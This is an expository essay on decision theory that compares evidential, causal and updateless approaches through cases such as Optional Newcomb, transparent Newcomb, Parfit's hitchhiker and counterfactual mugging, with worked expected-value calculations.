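Brian Skyrms noted in 1982 that an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem would pay not to learn what is in the opaque box. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Optional Newcomb, the experimenters show you the box's contents before you choose unless you pay them $1, and a reliable predictor has already forecast both whether you will pay and which boxes you will take.

An EDT agent knows that if it sees the contents, it will take both boxes whatever they are, so seeing them is evidence that the million is missing. If it doesn't see them, it will take one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, it expects $11,000 if it sees the contents and $990,000 if it doesn't. It should therefore pay the dollar to avoid seeing them, and would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent won't pay, because the contents are already fixed and it will take both boxes either way.

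Isaacs and Levinstein do not regard this as EDT's worst result, because the payment prevents a later choice that the agent already expects to regret. If the agent could bind itself to one-boxing, it would do so and keep the dollar. An updateless agent acts as if it had bound itself, so it can look into the box without paying.

They therefore built a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He first goes through two rounds in a cell. In the first, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, and the second round follows the same rules. John is sure he decides the same way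 every time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light and does not know which round it is.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red flash means he has a 90% chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, the two flashes are either red then red, or green then red. After two reds, his chance of torture is 90%, because the rigged second flash carries no information. After green then red, it is 50%, because the two honest signals cancel out. Since he may be in either situation, his overall chance of torture is below 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays if he cares much more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, even though the coin landed before he entered the cell.

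The calculation depends on how John should treat evidence about which round he is in. On one minority view, he learns from a red flash only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then 0.495 ÷ 0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his money. To avoid the dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that no two flashes look alike. On all the major views of such evidence, when John sees a dim red light, his chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. If he values escaping torture at $1,000,000, that difference is worth about $33,000 to him.

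EDT's defenders often argue from results, challenging two-boxers to explain why one-boxers end up richer. Here the captors torture payers as often as non-payers, and the payers also lose money. Their willingness to pay only means that they see bad news more often, so each instance of it is weaker evidence. The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because the correlation runs through John's actual choice and not through an urge he might notice first. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that EDT would plausibly give a different verdict if it also required *ratifiability*, which means that an option must still look best once you are sure you will choose it. They doubt the requirement, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

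As with the termites, the problem arises only when an agent both follows EDT and updates. On the prior, the chance of torture is one half under either policy and paying only loses money, so an updateless EDT agent would leave the light alone.

### Committing early

Both EDT and CDT agents will sometimes pay to bind themselves, but at different moments. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe how a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem wants to commit to taking one box before the predictor examines it, because the commitment will cause the predictor to put in the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, that commitment is worth up to $979,000 to the agent before the examination and nothing afterward. An EDT agent doesn't need to commit in the ordinary problem, since it will take one box anyway, but if the boxes were transparent, it would pay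 to commit before looking into them.

The termite letter reverses the positions. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would pay up to $990 to be made unable to pay the predictor, if the predictor takes the restriction into account. A CDT agent would pay nothing for this, because it will refuse to pay the predictor anyway.

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not think changes of this kind refute either theory, since defenders of each can name an event that explains the change. For CDT in Newcomb's problem, the event is the agent's loss of causal influence over the box. For EDT with transparent boxes, it is the agent seeing the contents, after which its choice is no longer evidence about them.

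A CDT agent's willingness to commit in advance also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky suggested offering the agent a binding promise to take only one box, before the prediction is made, and another never to smoke, before any cancer spreads. The agent would readily accept the first and decline the second, because its promise can affect the prediction but not whether it has the lesion.

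### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main argument is that a CDT agent gives away money it could keep by walking away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and you both know it.

An EDT agent expects either box to hold $3 with probability 25% if it buys it, so the expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and it declines. A CDT agent evaluates the boxes using its probabilities for their contents before it takes its own choice into account. If it assigns probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ to the seller having predicted that it would buy box 1 and box 2, then the boxes hold money with probabilities 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ + *p*₂ is at most 1, at least one of the two is ½ or less, and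 the corresponding box holds money with probability at least ½. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the CDT agent buys it. Once it has paid, the agent takes its own purchase as evidence, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and regrets the deal.

A second version adds an earlier day. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the offer if the agent pays her $0.20. The CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It loses a certain $0.20, when it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. On Monday the agent treats Tuesday's choice as evidence about the boxes, but on Tuesday it no longer does. Unlike in the Newcomb case, no event between the two days explains this change.

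Updating does not cause this loss, because the buyer has seen nothing that bears on the boxes' contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a form of CDT that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. It would never pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on either day is a better plan. But when the boxes are offered with no earlier decision, it still buys one. It would decline only if the prediction counted as an effect of the policy, as it does in the model where updateless CDT takes one box.

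Two related arguments use the difference between a CDT agent's estimates before and after it acts. *Dutch-Booking CDT* offers the agent a bet on the outcome as part of the act, when the agent uses causal expectations, and a new bet immediately afterwards. Suppose a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the million is there with probability ½. While taking both boxes, it will pay $0.49 for a ticket worth $1 if the million is there. A moment later it will think the ticket is worth about a cent and sell it back for $0.02. An agent that fully expected to take both boxes would already think the million unlikely and would not buy the ticket at that price. In *Frustration and Delay*, the agent must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, after a scan has forecast its eventual pick. It can choose now, or accept $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A CDT agent turns down the $1,000 and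 foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

Causal theorists can deny that anyone could predict them well enough, but the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. With an accuracy of ½ + ε, the seller profits from any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost in about 2.2 million against human players. The buyer could instead choose by tossing a coin the seller cannot predict, but a seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could empty both boxes. Tossing then has a negative causal expected value, so the CDT agent goes back to choosing for itself. Another repair has the agent hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. Such an agent declines to buy a box and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

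Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the premise that CDT recommends buying. He thinks you should choose an option only if it maximises expected utility by your probabilities at the moment of choice, which take your own inclination into account. If you are about to buy box 1, you should think that box 2 probably has the money. If you are about to buy nothing, you should think that both do. No option meets the condition, so you should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how your indecision will end, each box has a 50% chance of holding the $3. You then expect to gain $0.50, which is more than an EDT agent gets, and you have no reason to pay on Monday.

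Schwarz concedes that the problem has no stable answer if the predictor can foresee how the indecision will end. He suggests that declining might still be better than buying, or that rationality gives no guidance. On the second suggestion, someone who expects to buy a box anyway could sensibly pay $0.20 on Monday to prevent it, as they might to prevent any other foolish purchase. This reply removes CDT's recommendation to buy, but it leaves a predictable agent without guidance in a case where EDT recommends declining.

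Yudkowsky and Soares retell a story with the same instability. Death has forecast which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. You value survival at $1,000,000, and someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1 that would give you an even chance of escaping. A CDT agent that treats Death's location as independent of its choice thinks one of the cities already offers at least an even chance, so it declines the coin and dies.

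### Judging a sequence of choices

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that such cases undermine the argument for two-boxing. Two-boxers hold that you shouldn't choose an act if you know some particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts this rule should also apply it to sequences of acts, and CDT breaks the extended rule in a problem called Newcomb Insurance.

The clear box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25. You should then bet on accuracy, since the predictor is almost always right. Knowing this, a CDT agent who expects to take one box does so, and will probably finish with $100 + $25 = $125. But taking both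 boxes and betting on inaccuracy would have paid $50 more whatever the predictor expected: $175 instead of $125 if it expected one box, and −$25 instead of −$75 if it expected two.

Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that you never have that alternative. When choosing boxes, you do not control your later bet, and when betting, you cannot change which boxes you took. Schwarz therefore thinks you should treat your later acts like those of another person. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would also have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. The original rule is to make the most of the situation you are in, and on Schwarz's view this is why it does not extend to sequences. Neal adds that no one could stage Newcomb Insurance by ordinary means, unlike Newcomb's problem.

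Schwarz admits that a case by J. Dmitri Gallow is more puzzling. You take one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has already filled the boxes. If it expected you to swap, your first box holds −$100 and the next holds nothing. If it expected you to keep your box, that box holds nothing and the next holds $100. Either way, the next box holds $100 more than yours, so a CDT agent swaps and ends up $60 down, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz replies, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor gave the CDT agent worse boxes. That reply is consistent, but critics who think one-boxers' winnings count in favor of one-boxing will find it no more persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem.

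### Where the two theories agree and disagree

The entries for CDT in the last two rows follow Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, which Schwarz disputes.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the second ball from the urn | bet on the other colour | bet on the other colour | Agree: the bet is no evidence about the ball. |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | Disagree: the choice is evidence about a prediction it does not cause. |
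| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | two boxes | Agree: the agent has seen the contents, so its choice adds no news about them. |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | Disagree: the choice is evidence about the twin's choice. |
| The same, after learning the twin's choice | defect | defect | Agree: nothing remains for the choice to indicate. |
| Smoking lesion, urge unnoticed | abstain | smoke | Disagree: smoking is evidence of the lesion. |
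| Smoking lesion, urge noticed | smoke | smoke | Agree: the urge already carries the evidence. |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | pay | refuse | Disagree: given the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites. |
| Paying $1 not to see into Newcomb's box | pay | don't pay | Disagree: staying ignorant is evidence that the million is there. |
| Paying $1 to rig John's light | pay | don't pay | Disagree: paying now is evidence of having paid before, which makes a red light less alarming. |
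| $1 boxes that may hold $3 | buy neither | buy one | Disagree: buying a box is evidence that it is empty. |
| Paying $0.20 to cancel that offer | don't pay | pay | Disagree: a CDT agent expects to buy at a loss, while an EDT agent expects to decline. |

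## Problems in which your policy affects what you will observe

Your policy can affect what you observe, as in the neighbour's original deal. An updateful agent ignores this effect because it chooses after making the observation.

### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes before you choose. The smaller box always holds $1,000. Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* explains how the predictor could work. It simulates what you would do if you saw $1,000,000 in the larger box. The predictor then puts $1,000,000 in the real larger box if the simulated chooser takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the simulated chooser takes both.

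A policy must now specify what you do if the box is full and what you do if it is empty, so there are four policies. The post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* calls them the one-boxer, the two-boxer, the conformist and the rebel. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what you would do on seeing a full box, whether you would take one box or both.

| Policy | On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Chance of seeing it full | Expected winnings |
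|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | take one | take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Conformist | take one | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Rebel | take both | take one | 1% | $10,010 |

The conformist's policy is best, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The two-boxer's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the same totals, but their footnote for the second uses $1,000,000 as the payoff for a two-boxer who finds the box full, which should be $1,001,000.

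The policy's entry for an empty box matters little. Taking both boxes in that case adds $10 to the policy's value if its entry for a full box is to take one, and $990 if that entry is to take both. The entry for a full box matters far more, because changing it from taking both to taking one raises the chance of seeing a million from 1% to 99%.

If you see the million, then under both EDT and CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the larger box is worth $1,000,000. If you see that the larger box is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking only the larger box is worth nothing. An updateful agent therefore takes both boxes in either case, and usually finds the larger box empty.

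CDT recommends taking both boxes here for the same reason as in the original problem, but EDT, which recommended one box there, now recommends two as well. The observation *screens off* the contents from the choice, meaning that once you have seen the box full, the probability that it is full is 1 whatever you do. An EDT agent that sees the million and considers taking both boxes concludes that the predictor would have made one of its rare mistakes, and still expects to leave with $1,001,000.

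This reasoning needs the predictor to be fallible, since EDT can't evaluate an action that has a probability of zero.

Transparent Newcomb also avoids an argument that David Lewis made in defence of two-boxing. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem rewards people for going against CDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) argued that no predictor could reward people for going against EDT unless the reward was a surprise. Once the predictor has convincingly announced a large reward for some choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. But Lewis was considering agents who could not see what the predictor had left for them. When they can see it, taking one box is no longer good news by the time they choose, and EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents even though they knew the rules from the start.

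### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a similar problem without boxes or a mysterious predictor. My car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and you are the only other driver. I promise you a large reward if you take me home, where I keep my money. But I can't lie convincingly, and I never do what I believe will be worse for me. Once I am home, paying you would be worse for me, so I know that I wouldn't pay. You can tell, so I spend the night in the desert.

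Parfit argues that I can't simply decide in the desert to keep my promise, because I can't decide to do something I know I will not do. To make that decision sincerely, I would have to believe that I had become someone who sometimes acts against his own interests.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker who is left behind dies rather than spending a bad night in the desert. Being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. On reaching the city, a CDT agent sees that paying would gain it nothing. An EDT agent sees that paying would be evidence that it will have less money, but no evidence about whether it survives. If the agents understand themselves well enough to foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind.

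Let V be the value of being rescued, F the fare, and R the probability that the driver judges a hitchhiker correctly. Counting death in the desert as zero, the two policies are worth

Pay: R × (V − F)

Refuse: (1 − R) × V.

With the figures above, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever

R > V / (2V − F),

which here is $1,000,000 / $1,999,000, or about 50.025%. A driver barely better than a coin toss is enough. The smaller the stakes are relative to the fare, the better the driver has to be. If a night in the desert would be only as bad as losing $2,000, the threshold rises to two thirds.

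A real driver might be better at spotting liars than at recognising honest people. Suppose she gives a ride to a fraction *a* of those who would pay and a fraction *b* of those who would not. Paying is then the better policy if (a − b) × V > a × F, meaning that the improvement in your chance of rescue is worth more than the fare you expect to pay. The article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which casts Paul Ekman, a psychologist who long studied facial expressions, as the driver, makes the same point about a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces. If the driver picks up everyone, *a* equals *b* and your policy has no effect on whether you reach the city, so refusing is better, as an updateful agent would say.

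These calculations assume that hitchhikers know what they will do. A lie detector responds to what you believe, so a CDT agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the ride and then keep the money. In the article, the driver asks follow-up questions, such as whether you have really thought through what you will do in town, which make this self-deception harder to maintain.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one box in transparent Newcomb, and the figures support this. If you count the $1,000 in the hitchhiker's bank account as part of every outcome, including death, the policy of paying is worth $990,010, the same as the conformist's policy, and the policy of refusing is worth $11,000, the same as the two-boxer's.

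Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is partly because dying is more vivid in one story and abandoned cash is more vivid in the other, and partly because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That conclusion also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for updateless theories. Someone who cares about keeping promises, or about the driver, has a reason to pay after arriving in the city, and both EDT and CDT can account for that reason. To test updatelessness, you have to imagine a hitchhiker with no such concerns, and it is much less obvious that this person should pay.

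A policy can also prevent a bad observation. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can predict the behaviour of a wealthy stock-trading program. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market a day after its release, costing him and the program at least $150 million each, unless the program first sends him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT or EDT program pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. A program whose policy is to refuse never receives the threat, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

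Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's forecast is imperfect. Suppose the crash costs exactly $150 million, and he threatens every program that would pay and, by mistake, a fraction *e* of those that would refuse. Refusing then costs $150 million × *e* on average and paying costs $100 million, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below two thirds. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, the policy affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites, which is why CDT gets that case right and this one wrong.

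### Which response the predictor forecasts

People sometimes describe transparent Newcomb more loosely, saying that the predictor fills the larger box if and only if it expects you to take one box. That wording is harmless in the original problem, but it leads to a contradiction when the boxes are clear, because you can see what the predictor forecast and do the opposite.

The rebel does this. If the predictor expects the rebel to take one box, it puts the million in the larger box, and the rebel takes both. If it expects the rebel to take both, it leaves the larger box empty, and the rebel takes only that one. Every forecast is wrong, so nobody can predict a rebel accurately. Whether the predictor fills the larger box or leaves it empty, the conformist makes its forecast correct, so the problem's description doesn't determine what the conformist will find.

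MacDermott and colleagues point out that this difficulty does not depend on any view of causation. Suppose someone reports only that the box was full in 99% of the cases where an agent took one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where the agent took both. A rebel's choices could not fit that report. In a causal diagram, the problem appears as a loop, because the forecast and the decision depend on each other.

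According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham avoids the problem by stipulating that agents may not follow such policies. This works, but it forbids something anyone could do by looking into the box. Alternatively, the predictor can forecast your response to one named observation, as in Drescher's simulation. The rebel would take both boxes on seeing a full one. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the rebel takes the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about how the rebel would respond to a full box, which the rebel never saw. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues recommend making a prediction depend on the agent's decision rule and never on the decision itself. The rule is the same whatever the agent sees, so the loop disappears.

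Drescher gives a related reason why the original problem needs an opaque box. Because you can't see the result of the simulation, the simulation doesn't have to predict its own outcome to predict you. With a clear box it would have to, unless it starts by assuming a particular result.

The predictor could just as well assume that you see an *empty* box, and fill the real one only if it predicts that you would then take one box. This changes which policy is best. The table compares the loose description with this version, again with a predictor that is 99% accurate.

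| Policy | Loose description: which forecasts would be correct? | Forecast of the response to an empty box: expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | only "one box" | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | only "both boxes" | $11,000 |
| Conformist | either | $10,990 |
| Rebel | neither | $990,990 |

The rebel, who makes the loose description contradictory, now does best. Because the rebel would leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, the rebel has a 99% chance of finding a full one, and taking both boxes when it is full loses nothing. The policy is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. EDT and CDT agents still take both boxes whatever they see, and expect $11,000. An updateless agent has to know which observation the predictor asks about, because the best policy in one version is worth about $11,000 in the other.

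### The argument for taking both boxes

Suppose you can see the million, and you know that you are the person at the boxes and not the predictor's simulation. The predictor has left and can't take the money back. You can go home with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, with no risk either way. In the original problem, a one-boxer could say that leaving the $1,000 made it more likely that the million was there. Here the million is in the box whatever you do, so you would be giving up $1,000 for something you already have. People who take both boxes seldom see the million, but you already see it, so those odds don't affect how much you can take home now.

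Among people who see a full box, two-boxers do better, as the updateful theorist calculates. Out of a thousand conformists and a thousand two-boxers, about 990 conformists and ten two-boxers see a full box, and each of those ten leaves with $1,000 more than any of the conformists. The updateful theorist compares only the people who have seen what you have seen, while the comparison that favours one-boxing also includes the 990 two-boxers who found an empty box.

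Drescher answers that if you were to take both boxes, the million would not be there, even though it is there and nothing can remove it. He first gives a simpler example, in which the laws of physics fix everything that happens, and considers whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to his right hand being up now. He can make sure that it was by raising his hand. This does not change or cause the past, but he thinks he has as much choice about that fact as about his hand. In the same way, he thinks you have a choice about whether the earlier state of the world led the predictor to fill the box. He admits that he has no theory of the "would be" relation this argument relies on, and that his verdict is too counter-intuitive to establish in a short talk.

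Lewis would have rejected the step from the present to the past. He distinguished ordinary counterfactuals, which hold the past fixed and describe what would follow from a different act, from "back-tracking" ones, which describe how the past would have had to differ to produce that act. He found only the ordinary kind persuasive, and by that standard, if you had taken both boxes, you would have been $1,000 richer. He also said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, and an updateful agent in front of an empty clear box can see that this is true.

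FDT agents reason in something like Drescher's way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent who sees a full box, considers taking both, and imagines a world where it would probably have seen an empty one. Updateless EDT also takes only the full box, but without supposing anything that contradicts what the agent sees. It compares expected payoffs of $990,010 and $11,000, both calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities. But these are prior probabilities, so defenders of updateless EDT still have to explain why someone who can see the million should give weight to the case where the box is empty.

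An updateful theorist can also give Parfit's reply to Gauthier here: being a one-boxer is to your advantage, but taking one box is irrational. Parfit supports this reply with a story about an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, and ending its effects early would be irrational, but Parfit says the man's acts while drugged are very irrational. So an act can be irrational even when it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

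The story shows this most clearly for acts that do nothing to deter the robber. While drugged, the man might hurt himself or his children, which would plainly be irrational. His refusal to open the safe is different, because the robber gives up only once he sees that the man will keep refusing. Leaving the $1,000 resembles that refusal, since the predictor fills the box because it expects you to leave the money. The two sides disagree about whether such acts are irrational, so the example does not settle the question.

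The updateful argument is more persuasive in the version where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on finding the box empty. An updateless agent who finds it empty knows the predictor was wrong, since a correct forecast would have put the million there. It still leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, because that policy had an expected value of $990,990 before it looked.

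## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a benefit in a case that did not occur

In transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects what it sees. An updateful agent can also do badly when its policy doesn't affect what it sees, if its payoff after one observation depends on what it would have done after a different one. The standard example is the coin deal in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*.

A predictor tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. On tails, it would ask you for $100. On heads, it would give you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. Nesov adds that the predictor is completely honest, that it can work out what you would do even when it never asks, and that you will not meet it again. If you were going to meet it again, paying now could lead it to expect payment in later rounds, which would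 be an ordinary reason to pay.

Given tails, paying leaves you $100 poorer and refusing leaves you where you were. Your choice can't bring you the $10,000, and it is no evidence that the money is coming, because you already know how the coin landed. EDT and CDT therefore both value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and both recommend refusing. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

Pay: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

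Refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0.

An updateless agent pays. Your policy doesn't affect the coin, only what you receive after heads, as in the case where the neighbour makes her offer to everyone.

An updateful agent could also get the benefit if it knew about the deal before the coin toss. Nesov suggests a contract under which you forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse to pay the predictor. After tails, you would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. He rules out such a contract by having you hear of the deal only after the coin has landed.

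### How good the odds and the predictor have to be

Let *q* be the probability, before the toss, that the predictor will ask you for money. Let *x* be the price, *R* the reward and *p* the probability that the predictor is right about what you would do. We take *p* to be the same for payers and refusers. If the predictor does not ask for money, payers receive the reward when it is right about them, and refusers receive it when the predictor is wrong.

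Pay: (1 − q) × p × R − q × x

Refuse: (1 − q) × (1 − p) × R

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that paying is the better policy whenever

(1 − q)(2p − 1)R > qx.

The factor 2p − 1 is how much being a payer raises your chance of the reward when there is no request. The left side is therefore a payer's expected gain, and the right side is the expected payment.

With Nesov's sums and a fair coin, paying is the better policy if (2p − 1) × $10,000 > $100, or p > 0.505. If the chance of a request, *q*, is 90%, the predictor has to be right more than 54.5% of the time, and if it is 99%, more than 99.5% of the time. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy as long as *q* is below 100/101, or about 0.99.

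*Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the case as a short program that starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each result of the coin. If the predictor is right, an agent that pays finishes with nothing in one run and $10,100 in the other, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 in both, so the difference is again $4,950. Dai requires only that paying make a forecast of payment more likely by a large enough margin, which is one percentage point for these sums, so the predictor doesn't have to be perfect.

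The probability *q* is the one you assign to tails before you hear the result. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, asks where the one half in the calculation comes from. It comes from the predictor's statement that the coin was fair, and it applies only until you hear the result, when your probability for tails becomes 1. Setting *q* = 1 turns the condition into 0 > *x*, which is false for every positive price. The updateful verdict thus follows from the same formula, with the updated probability in place of the prior.

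A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's. If you will meet the rival with probability *n* and Nesov's predictor otherwise, paying is worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and refusing is worth n × $10,000, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, an updateless agent should refuse.

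To justify paying Nesov's predictor, an updateless agent must have thought in advance that it was sufficiently more likely to meet a predictor who rewards payers than one who rewards refusers. It can't dismiss the rival predictor because Nesov's is the one it actually met, since that would mean updating on its observation.

### Keeping a card secret

The mugging can seem contrived because a stranger rewards you for something you never do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game with the same structure and a more familiar motive. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob is in another room but reasons well about how Alice thinks. He then states his honest probability *b* that the card is high, and Alice loses *b*² dollars. They play once, and Alice has drawn a low card.

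If she shows the low card, Bob's probability is zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high. She then loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. Hiding every card is the better policy, although it costs her 25 cents she could have saved when the card is low. If the chance of a high card is *h*, hiding every card costs *h*² dollars on average and showing only the low ones costs *h* dollars. Hiding is therefore better unless the card is certain to be high or certain to be low.

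Alice's problem in this game comes from wanting to keep a secret, not from an odd offer. She can hide a high card only if she also keeps quiet when she has nothing to hide. But she benefits from this policy when she draws a high card, and this time she hasn't.

### Who receives the gain

Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes *mixed-upside* cases, such as the mugging, from *all-upside* cases, in which ignoring an observation seems less harmful. Updateless reasoning improves your own situation in all-upside cases. In mixed-upside cases, it benefits other possible versions of you, who you no longer believe exist when you decide.

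Demski's example of the first kind is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is so much simpler than you that you can work out its forecast before choosing. If you use that knowledge, you will take both boxes whatever the forecast was. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If you choose as though you didn't know the forecast, you take one box and find $1,000,000 in it. Parfit's hitchhiker is similar if the driver is never wrong, because everyone who pays the fare in the city has already had the ride.

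If a thousand payers and a thousand refusers face the mugging with a perfect predictor, about 500 payers receive $10,000 each and the other 500 pay $100 each, for a total gain of about $4.95 million. The refusers get nothing. But among the people whom the predictor asks for money, every payer ends up $100 worse off than every refuser. These payers can cite only other payers' winnings to justify their choice, unlike a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who can cite the million she is about to collect.

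A commenter objected to Demski that in both kinds of case the gain goes to a different possible self. The commenter said the difference is that the person facing the mugger exists whatever she chooses, whereas someone in Agent Simulates Predictor can make a choice that prevents her situation from arising. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. A commitment in an all-upside case replaces some possibilities with definitely better ones, while a commitment in a mixed-upside case is a gamble, and whether it is a good one depends on the prior.

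This dependence on the prior makes mixed-upside cases harder to defend. In the discussion under the post, Demski grants that some muggings are bad deals, such as giving up $10 in the real world for $1,000,000 in a world that was always incredibly unlikely. By the condition above, with a perfect predictor, that offer is worth accepting only if the winning case had a prior probability above about one in 100,000. Two agents with different priors could therefore disagree about paying even if they now agree on every fact about the world. The problem is worse when the mugging depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin, because the agent then has to decide how much mathematics to treat as unknown.

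Another comment on Nesov's post defends paying with an everyday example. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Readers agreed that you owe it to him. But as with the hitchhiker, you have other motives for paying. You want to protect the friendship, and you want your friend to take such chances for you again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings if he had thought you would not cover a loss.

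### The objection that the other case does not exist

The refuser argues that being a refuser would have cost you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so you have lost nothing. Repeating that you would have lost the money doesn't answer this argument, because the refuser already accepts that and denies that it matters now. Nesov took the argument seriously, and ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning. One easy reply to the refuser is that a version of you might really collect the $10,000, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Nesov rules out this reply by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all such branches.

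One commenter argues for paying by considering what sort of person you should want to be. If the predictor arrived and told you that the coin had landed heads, but that you get nothing because you would have refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. You could just as easily meet this version of the predictor as the one who asks for money, so you should want to be that sort of person now, which requires paying when asked.

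This argument works for someone who does not yet know how the coin landed. Once you know it landed tails, judging dispositions instead of acts makes no difference unless you also stop using that knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about choosing policies. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the point to the mugging. If the result was determined all along, an updateful evaluation of your dispositions gives no weight to heads, so the disposition to refuse comes out $100 ahead.

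The refuser can also blame the lack of notice. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it is no mark against standard decision theory if it leads agents to disaster only because they can't bind themselves. The refuser can likewise say that she would have signed Nesov's $1,000 contract if she had been able to, and that it was bad luck that she couldn't. Meacham concludes that we should reject this defence. If he is right, the refuser can't excuse her loss in this way, but she can still deny that tails has cost her anything.

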